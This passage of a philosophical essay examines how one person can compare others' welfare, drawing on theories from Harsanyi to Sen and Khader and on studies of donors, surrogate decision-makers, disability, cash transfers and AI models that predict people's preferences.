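Someone who wants to base comparisons on extended preferences could accept that people disagree and try to combine their rankings. Greaves and Lederman argue that this leads to a trilemma. The first difficulty is that the combined ranking can form a cycle. Suppose there are two plans, A and B, and Mara and Tomas each prefer A for their own lives.

1. If welfare depends on people's own preferences, being Mara under A is better than being Mara under B, and being Tomas under A is better than being Tomas under B.
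2. Suppose also that everyone, including Mara and Tomas, would rather be Mara under B than Tomas under A, and would rather be Tomas under B than Mara under A.
3. If everybody's agreement counts, then Mara under A is better off than Mara under B, who is better off than Tomas under A, who is better off than Tomas under B, who is better off than Mara under A.

This can happen only if Mara ranks Tomas's two possible lives differently from how he ranks them. Harsanyi ruled that out with his principle of acceptance, which requires anyone who imagines being Tomas to accept Tomas's own preferences. But an academic who thinks little of a banker's values might well say that if she had to have those values, she would rather leave them unsatisfied and spend her life on research. She could meet ordinary standards of information and rationality and still prefer this. So the theory may imply that what Tomas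 prefers for himself is not better for him, even though it was meant to respect his preferences.

The second option is to say that fully informed and rational people never prefer a worse life to a better one. Two lives then become incomparable whenever two such people disagree about which is better. If even one informed person in a country of millions regarded education as a curse, nobody could say that an educated life is better than an otherwise identical uneducated one.

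The third option removes the disagreement by definition, since people count as rational only if their preferences match the truth about which lives are better. Greaves and Lederman compare this to saying that 1 + 1 = 2 because rational people believe it, and then defining rational people as those with true beliefs about arithmetic.

Greaves and Lederman's argument is convincing against theories that derive every fact about welfare from preferences, but less so against Lena's use of the method. She may learn something by imagining both lives, even if the exercise isn't what makes her conclusion true.

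### Sympathy and interpretation

Adler's *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* (2014) keeps Harsanyi's framework but replaces empathy with sympathy. In Harsanyi's version, Lena imagines taking over Mara's life. According to Gandjour's summary, Adler points out that some features of a life can't be taken over. Someone born in 1980 can't imagine being born in the first century BC and still being the same person. A spectator may also have the wrong kind of preference. If she is perfectly impartial, she won't care whether she is the person with $20,000 or the one with $100,000 in the same society, although the second is clearly better off.

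In Adler's version, Lena stays herself and asks what she would want for Mara if she cared about Mara without reservation. She takes Mara's preferences into account but doesn't have to treat them as decisive. This is closer to how a good friend gives advice, and it deals with both problems. It also gives Lena more room to substitute her own values for Mara's.

Greaves and Lederman read Adler as relying on sympathetic observers' beliefs about who is better off when those observers compare two different people. They object that a belief that Mara is better off can't be what makes her better off. This objection seems fatal if the aim is to derive comparisons from preferences alone, but not very serious if the aim is only to describe how a careful person arrives at a comparison. Gandjour objects instead that the method only ranks people by who is better off and doesn't measure by how much. Lena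 needs the amounts because she has to weigh a gain against a loss.

Donald Davidson argued that translators must assume broad agreement in beliefs, and he thought that interpreting people also involves comparing their desires with one's own. To make sense of what Tomas does, Lena has to attribute desires to him, and she uses her own as a guide. Gandjour reports Ruth Weintraub's reply that this only makes an interpreter use the same scale for everybody, and doesn't show that two people at the same point on the scale want something equally strongly. So Davidson may be right about how people arrive at comparisons, but he hasn't shown that the comparisons are correct.

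### Deciding whose benefit counts for more

Broome is sure that we can compare different people's welfare, and concludes that the basis must be something other than preferences. A hedonist can compare people's pleasures and pains, and someone who defines welfare by a list of goods can compare how much of each good people have. Both still need a way to weigh one good against another, such as friendship against knowledge.

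In *Lessons from economics*, Broome suggests that calling one quantity of welfare greater than another plausibly means that it counts for more when somebody weighs the two against each other. Lena had assumed that she must measure Mara's gain and Tomas's loss before deciding whom to favour. If Broome is right, she must first make moral judgments about whose benefit counts for more, because the measurements come from those judgments.

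If Lena doesn't yet know whom to favour, she can start from a comparison she finds easier. Suppose she judges that getting Tomas the supper instead of nothing would count for exactly as much as getting Mara the hut instead of nothing. Then 7 of his units equal 10 of hers, *k* is about 1.43, and she ought to choose the hut. If she can't accept that, she has to revise one of her two judgments. People use clear cases to settle unclear ones in roughly the same way elsewhere in ethics.

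A theorem of Harsanyi's supports adding up people's utilities, but leaves the rates of exchange to Lena. Greaves states its three assumptions:

- what is better for each individual, including among gambles, obeys the rules of standard decision theory
- what is better overall obeys them too
- if a gamble is at least as good as another for everybody, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for somebody, it is better overall

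It follows that what is better overall corresponds to a sum of individual utilities, but only if we choose the right utility function for each person from all those that represent their preferences. Lena can conclude from the theorem that some value of *k* is correct, but not which one.

Broome's suggestion is a problem for prioritarians, who think that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Lena might give the supper extra weight because Tomas has been lonely. She could mean that he would gain more from it, or that he would gain the same amount but it matters more because he is badly off. If the size of a gain is simply how much it counts, these are the same claim. Broome therefore thinks that prioritarians need an independent account of how to measure welfare. They do, but people seem to understand the difference between the two claims, which is some reason to doubt that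 size and moral weight are the same.

### A way out of Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that giving up comparisons has a high price. Suppose Lena wants a general rule that takes everybody's ranking of three or more options and produces an overall ranking. Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, sets out the conditions that Arrow thought such a rule should meet:

- It works for any rankings that people might have.
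- If one option is better than another for everybody, it is better overall.
- The order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- Nobody is a dictator, whose ranking settles the overall order whatever other people's interests are.

Arrow showed that no rule meets all of them. Amartya Sen's influential explanation was that the rule has too little information. From the rankings alone, Lena knows that Mara ranks the hut above the supper and Tomas does the reverse, but she can't tell whether Mara's whole year depends on the hut or she only slightly prefers it.

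If Lena knows everybody's utilities on a common scale, she can add them up. This method works for any set of utilities, respects unanimity and makes nobody a dictator. How the hut compares with the supper doesn't depend on the choir. If she can compare people's levels of utility, she can also use Rawls's approach.

The common scale is essential, because knowing how strongly each person prefers one option to another on a private scale isn't enough. If each person's scale can be stretched separately, the units are arbitrary, and stretching one scale shouldn't change the overall ranking. A sum fails this test, as Lena found when she doubled Tomas's numbers, and Arrow's impossibility result applies again. The range and variance methods pass it, but they violate the condition that the order of two options should depend only on those two, which is why the choir and the dance class could change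 the winner.

Extended preferences have a related problem, because someone has to combine the differing rankings of lives. In *Aggregating extended preferences*, Lederman and Greaves (2017) recommend that anyone who still wants to use extended preferences give up that same condition. Giving it up may be more acceptable than it sounds, since irrelevant options can carry some information about how much people care. But Mara could fairly complain if she lost the hut because a choir stayed open.

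Nebel questions the requirement that the ranking stay the same under every change of scale. When Lena doubles Tomas's numbers, she may be measuring the same benefits in units half the size, or describing a Tomas who gets twice as much good out of everything. The numbers are the same either way, but she should change her mind only in the second case. The doubling example therefore shows that utilities alone can't distinguish the two cases, not that comparisons are meaningless. Anyone who believes in comparisons has to explain what does distinguish them.

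### When the comparison is only rough

Sen pointed out that comparisons don't have to be all or nothing. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), he discusses Nero, who supposedly enjoyed himself while Rome burned. To say that total welfare fell, we have to believe that everyone else's misery outweighed Nero's delight, but we don't need an exact rate of exchange between them.

Sen's method, which he called partial comparability, replaces the single value of *k* with a range of values. One option is better than another if it has the larger sum for every value in the range. If Lena is confident only that *k* is between 1 and 1.4, the hut is better than the supper, because the whole range is below 1.5. If she can say only that *k* is between 1 and 2, she can't rank the hut against the supper, though both are still better than the choir and doing nothing. With no limits on *k*, she can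 rank one option above another only if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody. As she narrows the range, she can rank more pairs of options and never has to reverse an earlier ranking.

Even a wide range is enough for many important decisions. Greaves and Lederman describe a man who gives five dollars towards a mosquito net for a child in a malarial region. Lena could be wrong by a factor of a hundred about how much he misses the money and still be right that the child gains more. Harsanyi thought sceptics had greatly exaggerated the difficulty of comparing ordinary pleasures and calamities. He found it much harder to judge the claims of people who said they greatly enjoyed an obscure kind of abstract art that he didn't enjoy himself. Lena may likewise find it harder to judge how much Mara loves an empty valley than how much a child gains from avoiding malaria.

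She should also ask why her comparison is rough. If *k* has an exact value that she doesn't know, she can act on her best estimate. An estimate of 1.3 would favour the hut, even if the true value might be 2. But perhaps *k* has no exact value, in which case Lena has nothing to estimate. Broome thinks that some lives are objectively better than others but doubts that every pair can be ranked, because lives contain goods of different kinds. Pivato's *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (2010) models rough comparisons as a ranking with gaps.

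Lena's lack of a verdict doesn't mean the hut and the supper are equally good. If they were, any small improvement to the supper would make it better than the hut. Suppose *k* can be anything from 1 to 2, and a better cook raises the supper's value for Tomas from 7 to 7.5. The hut is better when *k* is below about 1.33, and the supper is better when *k* is above that, so Lena still has no verdict. The supper is better for every value of *k* in the range only if it is worth more than 9 to Tomas.

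She therefore needs some other way to decide in such cases, and tossing a coin or letting Mara and Tomas take turns wouldn't wrong either of them. But she shouldn't make each decision without regard to the earlier ones. She might plan the supper with the better cook, switch to the hut because the supper isn't better than the hut, and later switch to the supper with the ordinary cook because the hut isn't better than that either. Each switch looks permissible, but together they leave Tomas with a worse supper and Mara no better off. Lena can avoid this by keeping to her plan unless a new one is better for every value of *k* that she takes seriously.

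## How well outsiders know what other people need

Lena's comparison can only be as good as her understanding of what the hut means to Mara and what the supper means to Tomas. Psychologists test this kind of understanding by asking one person to guess another's answers to a set of questions and comparing the guesses with the real answers. These tests assume that people are right about themselves, which is usually sensible but sometimes doubtful.

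### Underrating other people's need for meaning

In *Demeaning*, Schroeder and Epley (2020) suspected that people notice others' bodily needs more easily than their psychological ones. Anyone who sees a man eating can infer that he was hungry, but his desire for a purpose in life isn't visible.

To test this, they wrote a scale of 15 items, three for each of the five levels in Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs. Food, drink and sleep are at the bottom of the hierarchy, safety and belonging are in the middle, and items such as self-respect, independence and a sense of purpose are at the top. Participants rate how important each item is to somebody. This is close to what a helper usually tries to guess, but it isn't quite the same as what the person must have to avoid serious harm, because people can care a lot about things they could do without.

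In the first study, 925 adults each rated the items from 1 to 7, either for themselves or for one other target. Psychological needs averaged at least 5.4 for oneself, a close friend and a lawyer, 4.9 for an elderly person, 4.2 for a child, 4.0 for a homeless person, 3.1 for a chimpanzee and 2.8 for a drug addict. The homeless person's average was therefore closer to the chimpanzee's than to the average for oneself. Ratings of physical needs varied much less, except that participants thought even food and sleep mattered less to the addict.

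Students rated their own psychological needs higher than other people's, but the gap was smaller for someone they knew well. When they compared themselves directly with others on a scale from −3 to 3, they rated their own needs 0.28 points higher than a friend's, 0.78 higher than an average peer's and 1.01 higher than a particular classmate's. In another study, 206 students said that they worked, travelled and relaxed more for psychological reasons than a fellow student did (a difference of 0.65 standard deviations across six activities). Eating breakfast was the only activity that showed no such difference.

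This doesn't prove that anyone misjudged a particular group, since an addiction might really crowd out other concerns. In their last two studies, Schroeder and Epley also questioned the people whose needs the others were guessing.

At a charity's Christmas event, 36 donors and 75 recipients rated the importance of food, love and meaning from 1 to 10. Donors rated all three about equally important to themselves, but for the typical recipient they guessed 8.8 for food, 8.1 for love and 6.8 for meaning. Their ratings of meaning for themselves and for recipients differed by 1.52 standard deviations, a very large gap. Recipients rated all three needs about equally, with an average of 8.4. When they had to rank the needs, they put meaning first on average, whereas donors had expected them to put it last.

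The final study compared 107 students at Berkeley with 101 homeless people who lived nearby.

| Average rating, from 1 to 10 | Satisfying hunger | Feeling respected | Meaning and purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, for themselves | 7.7 | 7.3 | 8.0 |
| Students, guessing for homeless people | 8.8 | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Homeless people, for themselves | 7.3 | 6.9 | 8.2 |

Both groups also read about two programmes that a local organisation was considering, one offering free meals and the other offering counselling, support groups and meditation. Among the homeless people, 52 percent would rather have attended the counselling programme, but only 24 percent of the students guessed that a typical homeless person would. When asked which programme the organisation should fund if it could afford only one, 44 percent of the homeless people chose the counselling programme, while 23 percent of the students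 guessed that a typical homeless person would.

The homeless people were almost evenly divided, so a student who guessed that they would choose the meals was narrowly wrong about which programme more of them would attend and right about which more of them would fund. Each student could name only one programme, so the figures don't show how large a majority the students expected. Some of the homeless participants may also have been able to get a free lunch elsewhere, which would make another one less useful to them even if food was as important to them as to anybody.

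The homeless people may also have exaggerated how much they care about meaning, since it sounds better than caring about food. Schroeder and Epley asked another 85 recipients from the same charity about themselves and about its typical recipient, and the averages for meaning were 7.9 and 7.2. These can't both be accurate, because the typical recipient is the average of people like them. Either they underrated one another or they flattered themselves. But even if the whole gap of 0.7 points was flattery, it is less than half of the roughly 1.6 points by which the donors' guess fell short. The comparison is rough, because it uses two different samples, but it suggests that most of the donors' error was real.

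The recipients guessed the donors' ranking correctly, which fits a wider pattern described in *Asymmetries in Mutual Understanding* (Talaifar, Buhrmester and colleagues, 2020). People with little status or power tend to understand those above them better than those people understand them. They have more reason to watch closely, because the others control what happens to them, and more chances to do so, because powerful people talk more and attract more notice. Recipients of charity also had an easier task, since giving to charity is itself a visible sign of wanting a meaningful life. But Lena should still take the pattern seriously, because she controls the budget, and Mara and Tomas have probably studied her more carefully than she has studied them.

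### Imagining and asking

Harsanyi and Adler both wanted Lena to use her imagination, either to picture being Mara or to care about Mara without reservation. Most people think such exercises work. Eyal, Steffel and Epley surveyed 336 people for *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), and about two thirds expected that imagining yourself in another person's place would help you read faces or predict a partner's tastes.

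Across 24 experiments, Eyal and colleagues found that telling people to adopt another person's perspective did not consistently improve their accuracy. In the nine experiments where people predicted what a partner or stranger liked or believed, the average effect on accuracy was −0.01 standard deviations.

A final experiment involved 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One partner predicted, on a seven-point scale, how much the other would agree with 20 statements. Some predictors got no particular instructions, some spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it, and others spent five minutes asking their partner about some or all of the statements.

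| What the predictor did | Exactly right, out of 20 | How many they thought they had right | Average miss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy | 4.9 | 12.6 | 1.46 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 4.0 | 13.5 | 1.71 |
| Asked about the even-numbered statements | 7.4 | 14.5 | 1.15 |
| Asked about the odd-numbered statements | 6.4 | 13.5 | 1.21 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.6 | 14.8 | 0.88 |

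Someone guessing at random would have got about three right. Unsurprisingly, people predicted an answer better after hearing it, although their partners answered in words, which the predictors still had to turn into numbers. It is more useful to know that people's confidence depended little on the method they had used. Those who imagined their partner's day thought they had done slightly better than those without instructions, when they had done worse.

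Imagination can still reduce bias. Eyal and colleagues found some signs that people relied less on their own opinions when they took another's perspective, but what they used instead was no more accurate. Couples often have similar opinions, so assuming that your partner agrees with you is a fairly good strategy, but it would mislead Lena, who likes company. Imagining Mara's winter might stop Lena from assuming that Mara would hate it, but she can't learn that way what Mara would like about it.

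### Relatives who must decide

Doctors can't ask patients who are unconscious or have advanced dementia what treatment they want, so they often turn to a relative, who is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. Researchers test how well relatives can do this by giving patients who can still answer and their relatives the same hypothetical cases.

Shalowitz and colleagues (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, combined 16 studies of how well surrogates predict patients' treatment choices, covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right 68 percent of the time. They did no better when the patient had picked them for the role, or when the two had already discussed the patient's wishes.

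An accuracy of 68 percent is hard to judge without a baseline. If 68 percent of patients would refuse a treatment, a stranger could do equally well by always guessing "refuse". We also can't tell from the figure whether relatives are bad at the task or the task is nearly impossible, because some patients have no settled view to predict.

A later review by Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, covers studies that include dementia or similar conditions. Surrogates' median accuracy was 71 percent, but individual studies ranged from 33 to 100 percent. The evidence was mixed on whether surrogates were more accurate after talking with the patient about care. In a 1998 study of 300 patient-surrogate pairs, surrogates had nearly twice the odds of being right if the patient had spoken to them in detail about end-of-life care. In a 2009 analysis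 of 2,750 pairs, surrogates who had such conversations were no more accurate than the rest.

This seems to contradict the experiment with couples, but those couples had discussed the exact statements a few minutes before the test. A family conversation may have taken place years earlier and been much vaguer. A mother who says she never wants to be a burden hasn't told her son whether to agree to antibiotics for her pneumonia.

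One study in Clayton's review had findings similar to those about homeless people. Among 267 people with cognitive impairment and their carers, the carers generally knew which values were important to the person they cared for, but underestimated how important 16 of the 24 values were.

Even a clearly stated wish may not reach the person who acts on it. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* (2026) describes a study at several hospitals that compared what patients said they wanted at the end of life with the orders in their medical records. The two agreed in only 30.2 percent of cases. Hospitals could probably do more good by recording patients' answers than by getting better at guessing them.

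### Living with a disability

Relatives may predict badly because they misjudge what an illness is like. In another study that Clayton and colleagues review, surrogates made more mistakes when they and the patient disagreed about how good life would be in the imagined condition.

Doctors often have a low opinion of life with a disability. In a survey of 714 American doctors that Lisa Iezzoni and colleagues published in 2021, 82 percent said that people with significant disabilities have a worse quality of life than other people. Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 people with disabilities for *The disability paradox* (1999), and 54 percent of those with moderate to serious disabilities called their own quality of life good or excellent.

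These two results don't strictly conflict, because 54 percent could still be lower than the figure for everybody else. A 2005 study by Jason Riis and colleagues is a better test. The researchers used handheld computers to ask kidney patients on dialysis and similar healthy people about their mood at random moments during a week. They found no evidence that the patients were less happy. The healthy people had expected dialysis to make them much more miserable than it seemed to make the patients.

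There are several ways to explain such a gap:

- **Outsiders make a mistake.** They think about the dialysis machine and forget that patients also eat breakfast, watch football and argue with their children.
- **The person has adapted.** Patients may have been as miserable as outsiders imagine at first, then changed their habits and goals. Outsiders would be right about the first month and wrong about the fifth year.
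- **The two groups use the scale differently.** A man of 85 may call his health excellent because he is comparing himself with other men of 85. He and a healthy student could then give the same rating to quite different conditions.

The dialysis study is some evidence against the last explanation, because people are less likely to compare themselves with others when asked about their current mood than when asked about their life as a whole. The study doesn't rule that explanation out, since a patient's idea of a good mood could also have shifted. The first two explanations can both be true, because outsiders who fail to foresee adaptation are making a mistake.

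Adaptation also has limits. In 2007, Richard Lucas used surveys that followed people in Germany and Britain for years before and after they became disabled. Their life satisfaction fell by at least 0.4 standard deviations on average and recovered very little. So an outsider who expects a disability to make someone's life worse may well be right but misjudge how much or in what way.

Asking people who have lived both with and without a medical condition doesn't settle how good life with it is, either. Dylan Smith and colleagues compared patients who had a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen for waste, with patients who had since had theirs reversed. The former patients rated life with a colostomy lower than the current patients did. Both groups had lived with one, so either the former patients remembered it as worse than it was, the current patients judged it too favorably, or the two groups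 meant different things by their ratings.

Lena can't choose among these explanations simply by trusting whoever has the experience. But a patient who reports a good life has given her evidence that a healthy person's shudder can't outweigh. (Whether contentment counts for less when someone has adjusted to unjust treatment is a moral question.)

### What recipients do with money

Cash is a useful test of outsiders' judgment, because a donor who gives cash doesn't have to guess what the recipient needs. At the Christmas event that Schroeder and Epley studied, 68 percent of the 50 recipients who named an ideal gift wanted cash or something like it, such as a gas card, and 14 percent wanted food. Of the 35 who knew what they were getting, 80 percent got food and nobody got cash.

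Ignorance doesn't fully explain this. When asked what recipients' ideal gift would be, 16 of 28 donors said cash or its equivalent. Many donors therefore knew what recipients wanted, but the charity's recipients still got food. Donors may have found food more convenient to give or more like a proper present, or they may not have trusted people with money.

David Evans and Anna Popova reviewed 19 studies in *Cash Transfers and Temptation Goods* (2017) to see whether poor people spend a lot of their cash transfers on drink and tobacco, as this kind of distrust implies. On average, spending on such goods fell by 0.18 standard deviations. The pattern held in Latin America, Africa and Asia, and for programmes with and without conditions.

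People who receive cash aid mostly spend it on things that donors would approve of. A 2024 analysis by Tommaso Crosta and colleagues combined 115 studies of 72 programmes that gave cash without conditions in low- and middle-income countries. Families who got cash ate more, owned more and sent more of their children to school, and their psychological well-being improved.

Homeless people are a harder case because donors distrust them more. In Vancouver, Ryan Dwyer and colleagues gave 7,500 Canadian dollars each to 50 homeless people and compared them with 65 others who got nothing extra. Over the next year, the recipients spent fewer days homeless, saved more and didn't spend more on alcohol, drugs or tobacco. In separate experiments, the public doubted that homeless people could manage money. However, the trial was small and excluded people with severe addictions or mental illness, and the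 public may mostly have been thinking of them.

These results are good evidence that donors are too pessimistic, but they don't show that each recipient bought what they most needed. A family that spends its money sensibly may still not buy a mosquito net if nobody has told them how malaria spreads. And one household can't use cash to buy a clean water supply if the village has no pipes. The argument for cash is strongest where people's needs differ and shops sell what they need.

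### Software that predicts people's answers

A statistical model might predict a patient's treatment preferences better than relatives do. Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed such a model, the "patient preference predictor", in 2014. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) explains that it would use large surveys to estimate how treatment preferences vary with characteristics such as age, education and religion, and then predict what an incapacitated patient would probably have wanted.

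Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, built the first patient preference predictor that uses machine learning, with data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. It predicts whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. They trained one model on demographic data, another on information that a hospital would probably have, and a third on more personal information about preferences. All three models predicted the person's choice more accurately than their partner did, and the best model was right 70.6 percent of the time.

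Strikingly, predictions from a few demographic facts could be more accurate than a partner's, but this result covers only one yes-or-no question. An accuracy of 70 percent still means that about three patients in ten would get the wrong decision, and it is only slightly above the 68 percent that Shalowitz and colleagues found for relatives in general.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, want to go further by training a language model on material by or about the individual patient. As of April 2026, they had not completed and tested a detailed prototype. They admit that nobody can fully check such a prediction for the patients who need it. An unconscious patient can't confirm it, and one who recovers may no longer want what they wanted before. The best available test is to compare predictions with the answers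 of people who can still speak for themselves.

Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that personalised patient preference predictors (P4s) face a dilemma. If a patient's emails and messages contain real evidence of what she would want, somebody should read it directly. If they don't, the model will rely on what people like her tend to want and present it as her own preference. This may be too simple, since no relative has time to read thirty years of email, and a model might find a pattern that no single message reveals. But her family couldn't easily tell whether the pattern was real.

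Researchers have done more work on predicting survey answers. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI system interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. They then gave a language model information about each person and told it to answer 150 questions from the General Social Survey as that person would. The participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart. The results below are from the current version of the study.

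| Basis of the prediction | Share of answers correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| The person's demographics | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The simulation covers 13.5 of the 20.2 points between always giving the most common answer and matching the person's own consistency, or about two thirds of the distance. This is more informative than dividing 72.8 by 79.5, which makes the simulation look 92 percent as good as the person at reproducing the person's answers. By that calculation, always giving the most common answer is 75 percent as good, even though it takes no account of the person. Demographics alone cover about a twentieth of the distance, which fits the finding that people from the same country differ nearly as much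 as people from different ones.

A person's own consistency is a benchmark for predictions of their answers, but a prediction can be more accurate than that. Suppose Tomas is often asked if he'd like to live alone, and he says no nine times in ten and yes on a bad day. Two of his answers will match 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but someone who always predicts "no" will be right 90 percent of the time. A program could therefore beat Tomas's own retest score without knowing anything about him that he doesn't.

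Predicting what people do was harder. Park and colleagues also had participants play economic games for real money. Two hours of conversation helped the model predict what else people would say, but not how they would play these games. Its average error was 0.29 with interviews and surveys and 0.27 with demographics alone, compared with 0.21 for the participants' own second attempt.

Another project, *Twin-2K-500* (2025), collected answers to more than 500 questions from each of over 2,000 people to build simulations of them known as digital twins. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), the basic twins were 71.7 percent accurate, or about 88 percent of the retest benchmark, and reproduced about half of the behavioural effects that the researchers tested. Again, the 88 percent doesn't show how well the twins distinguish individuals. A program that predicts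 5 out of 10 for everybody's love of solitude may never be very far off, but it can't distinguish Mara from Tomas. For this reason, *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), which compares twins with their human counterparts in 19 studies, measures correlation as well as accuracy.

### When people are wrong about themselves

This evidence supports the claim that outsiders are often wrong about what other people need and want. Most of the studies couldn't show whether insiders are always right, because they used the insider's answer as the correct one.

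Studies have found that insiders also make mistakes. The healthy people in the dialysis study underestimated their own moods, both in advance and in recall, though the patients were quite accurate about theirs. Park's participants changed their answers to about one in five questions after only two weeks. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) cites a review in which roughly 30 percent of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care unpredictably. Changing your mind isn't necessarily a mistake, since your illness may have got worse or you may have learned something. But if a patient asks for a ventilator in March and refuses it in June without having changed their mind, one of those answers was wrong.

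An insider's word deserves more weight on some questions than on others. Mara is a very good judge of whether she enjoyed last weekend alone. If she has never spent more than three days by herself, she is a worse judge of how she'll feel after six weeks of it, and somebody who has spent a winter in a hut may know more. If she develops a cough, a doctor will probably know better than she does whether she needs an antibiotic. Railton's dehydrated traveller similarly knew that he wanted milk but was wrong to think it would help him.

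An outsider can therefore know what a person needs better than that person does, but usually because of specific knowledge, such as medical training or having tried the same thing. Lena has no such knowledge about solitude. She should ask Mara what she expects from the winter, ask again a few weeks later, and suggest two weeks in the hut before the snow comes.

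## When an outsider may criticise or override another person's values

Suppose Mara tries two weeks in the hut and comes back delighted. She now wants to spend the whole winter there without a radio, and Lena still thinks this is a bad idea. Lena can keep her opinion to herself, tell Mara, or try to stop her. Lena can hardly help having an opinion, and telling Mara would lead to an awkward evening at most. But stopping Mara would take the decision away from her, so Lena would need a much better reason to do it.

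People who want to override a choice often argue that it isn't really the chooser's own, because bad circumstances shaped it.

### The fox and the grapes

In a fable by Aesop, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster uses the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued 2016) to raise a problem for utilitarians who measure welfare by satisfied wants. On their view, keeping the fox away from the grapes doesn't reduce his welfare, because he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he was sure he couldn't get them, so his indifference seems a poor reason for keeping them from him.

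Elster calls such preferences adaptive because people form them by adjusting to the options they have. He thinks utilitarianism fails here in two ways. Satisfying an adaptive preference isn't good enough, since the fox would have been better off with the grapes. And if people's preferences adapted completely, any policy would satisfy them, so their preferences couldn't help anyone choose a policy. For example, if girls come to want an education only where there is a school for them, they get what they want whether or not there is one.

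But people also adjust to their limits in ways that nobody objects to. A short woman who gives up basketball for climbing isn't fooling herself. Elster calls deliberate adjustment "character planning" and accepts it, but Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that Elster never explains how it differs from the fox's change of mind about the grapes. The difference can't just be that the fox's change is unconscious, because people don't consciously decide to feel hungry or sleepy either.

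Shaping their desires to fit their deeper preferences can't be what distinguishes character planners either. Colburn cites Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife whose upbringing taught her to value obedience. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but wishes she did. If she changes her desire to fit that deeper wish, she hardly seems more independent.

Colburn argues that adaptive preferences depend on covert influence, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of what explains the preference. If the fox admitted that he calls the grapes sour because they are out of reach, he couldn't go on believing that they are sour. The climber can say exactly why she gave up basketball, so the influence on her isn't covert.

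Colburn's test works well for the fox but less well for injustice. A girl who has no school to attend might deliberately teach herself not to want an education because wanting one makes her miserable. By this test, her contentment is her own, but her government still has to justify the lack of a school.

### Khader's narrower test

Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum are more interested in deprivation than in self-deception. People who get used to having very little may report greater well-being than their circumstances warrant, according to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*. This is one reason to judge a society by what its members can do and be rather than by how happy they say they are.

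The philosopher Serene Khader thinks that Sen and Nussbaum make deprived people seem too passive. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review of her book, she takes them to believe that such people generally don't want what is good for them, or don't feel entitled to it. She replies that this is true only in some areas of their lives. A woman who always eats last, for example, may fight hard for her daughter's schooling. The reviewer agrees but doubts that Sen and Nussbaum had missed this.

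Khader counts a preference as adaptive if it meets three conditions:

- It is inconsistent with basic flourishing.
- The person formed it in conditions that don't support basic flourishing.
- The person might be persuaded to change it by examining it critically and experiencing better conditions.

She requires harm but, unlike Elster, doesn't require the process to be unconscious or the preference to be irrational. A well-fed fox who persuades himself that he doesn't want some grapes wouldn't qualify, because going without them doesn't harm him.

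Khader also describes three mistakes that outsiders make. They may assume that a person who makes the best of a bad situation would make the same choice if she had better options. They may not notice that she gave up one good to protect another. Or they may take an unfamiliar way of life for a deprived one.

### A wife who accepts the risk of HIV

To illustrate the second mistake, Khader describes a woman who has unprotected sex with her husband despite the risk of HIV. Refusing would anger him, and she depends on him for her income and physical security. Suppose another woman does the same thing because she believes that a good wife never refuses, and knows perfectly well that her upbringing taught her this. The tests seem to give these results:

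| Is her preference adaptive? | She accepts the risk to stay safe and fed | She believes a wife may never refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Elster | No, she still wants protection | Only if she came to believe it, without realising, because she couldn't refuse |
| Colburn | No, she knows why she accepts it | No, she knows where the belief came from |
| Sen and Nussbaum, as Khader reads them | No, she is trying to protect herself | Yes, she doesn't feel entitled to refuse |
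| Khader | Unclear | Yes, if she might give up the belief in better conditions |

Khader's verdict on the first woman is unclear. The case seems to meet all three of her conditions, but Khader denies that the woman really prefers unprotected sex or is failing to stand up for herself. *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* takes Khader's taxonomy to include forced trade-offs like this one and argues that it shouldn't. Its example is a mother who marries for money because she can't otherwise feed her daughter. A review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* similarly asks why anyone should call such preferences adaptive when they are simply choices made under bad conditions.

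That seems right. The first woman's choice reflects her husband's behaviour more than her values, and persuading her to stand up to him might put her in more danger. Khader partly agrees, saying that when a choice is rational, outsiders should try to change only the conditions. The second woman is harder to help. To find out whether she would give up her belief if her conditions improved, somebody has to offer her better conditions, which would be worth offering whatever the answer.

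### When disabled people say they are content

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has argued that the capability approach would dismiss many physically disabled people's preferences as adaptive. If an official is certain that blindness is a deprivation, a blind woman's contentment looks like the result of no longer wanting what she can't have. The happier she says she is, the better she seems to have adapted, so nothing she says can count against the official's view. Begon (2018), in *Disability, rationality, and justice*, calls pervasive mistrust of already underrepresented groups a serious epistemic injustice, meaning that it wrongs people as sources of knowledge.

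Khader's test has a similar problem, because somebody has to decide what basic flourishing includes. She uses a deliberately vague and minimal conception, which outsiders then refine by deliberating with the people concerned. This helps if the outsiders are willing to learn from those people. But if an official counts eyesight as part of basic flourishing from the start, every contented blind person will meet Khader's first condition.

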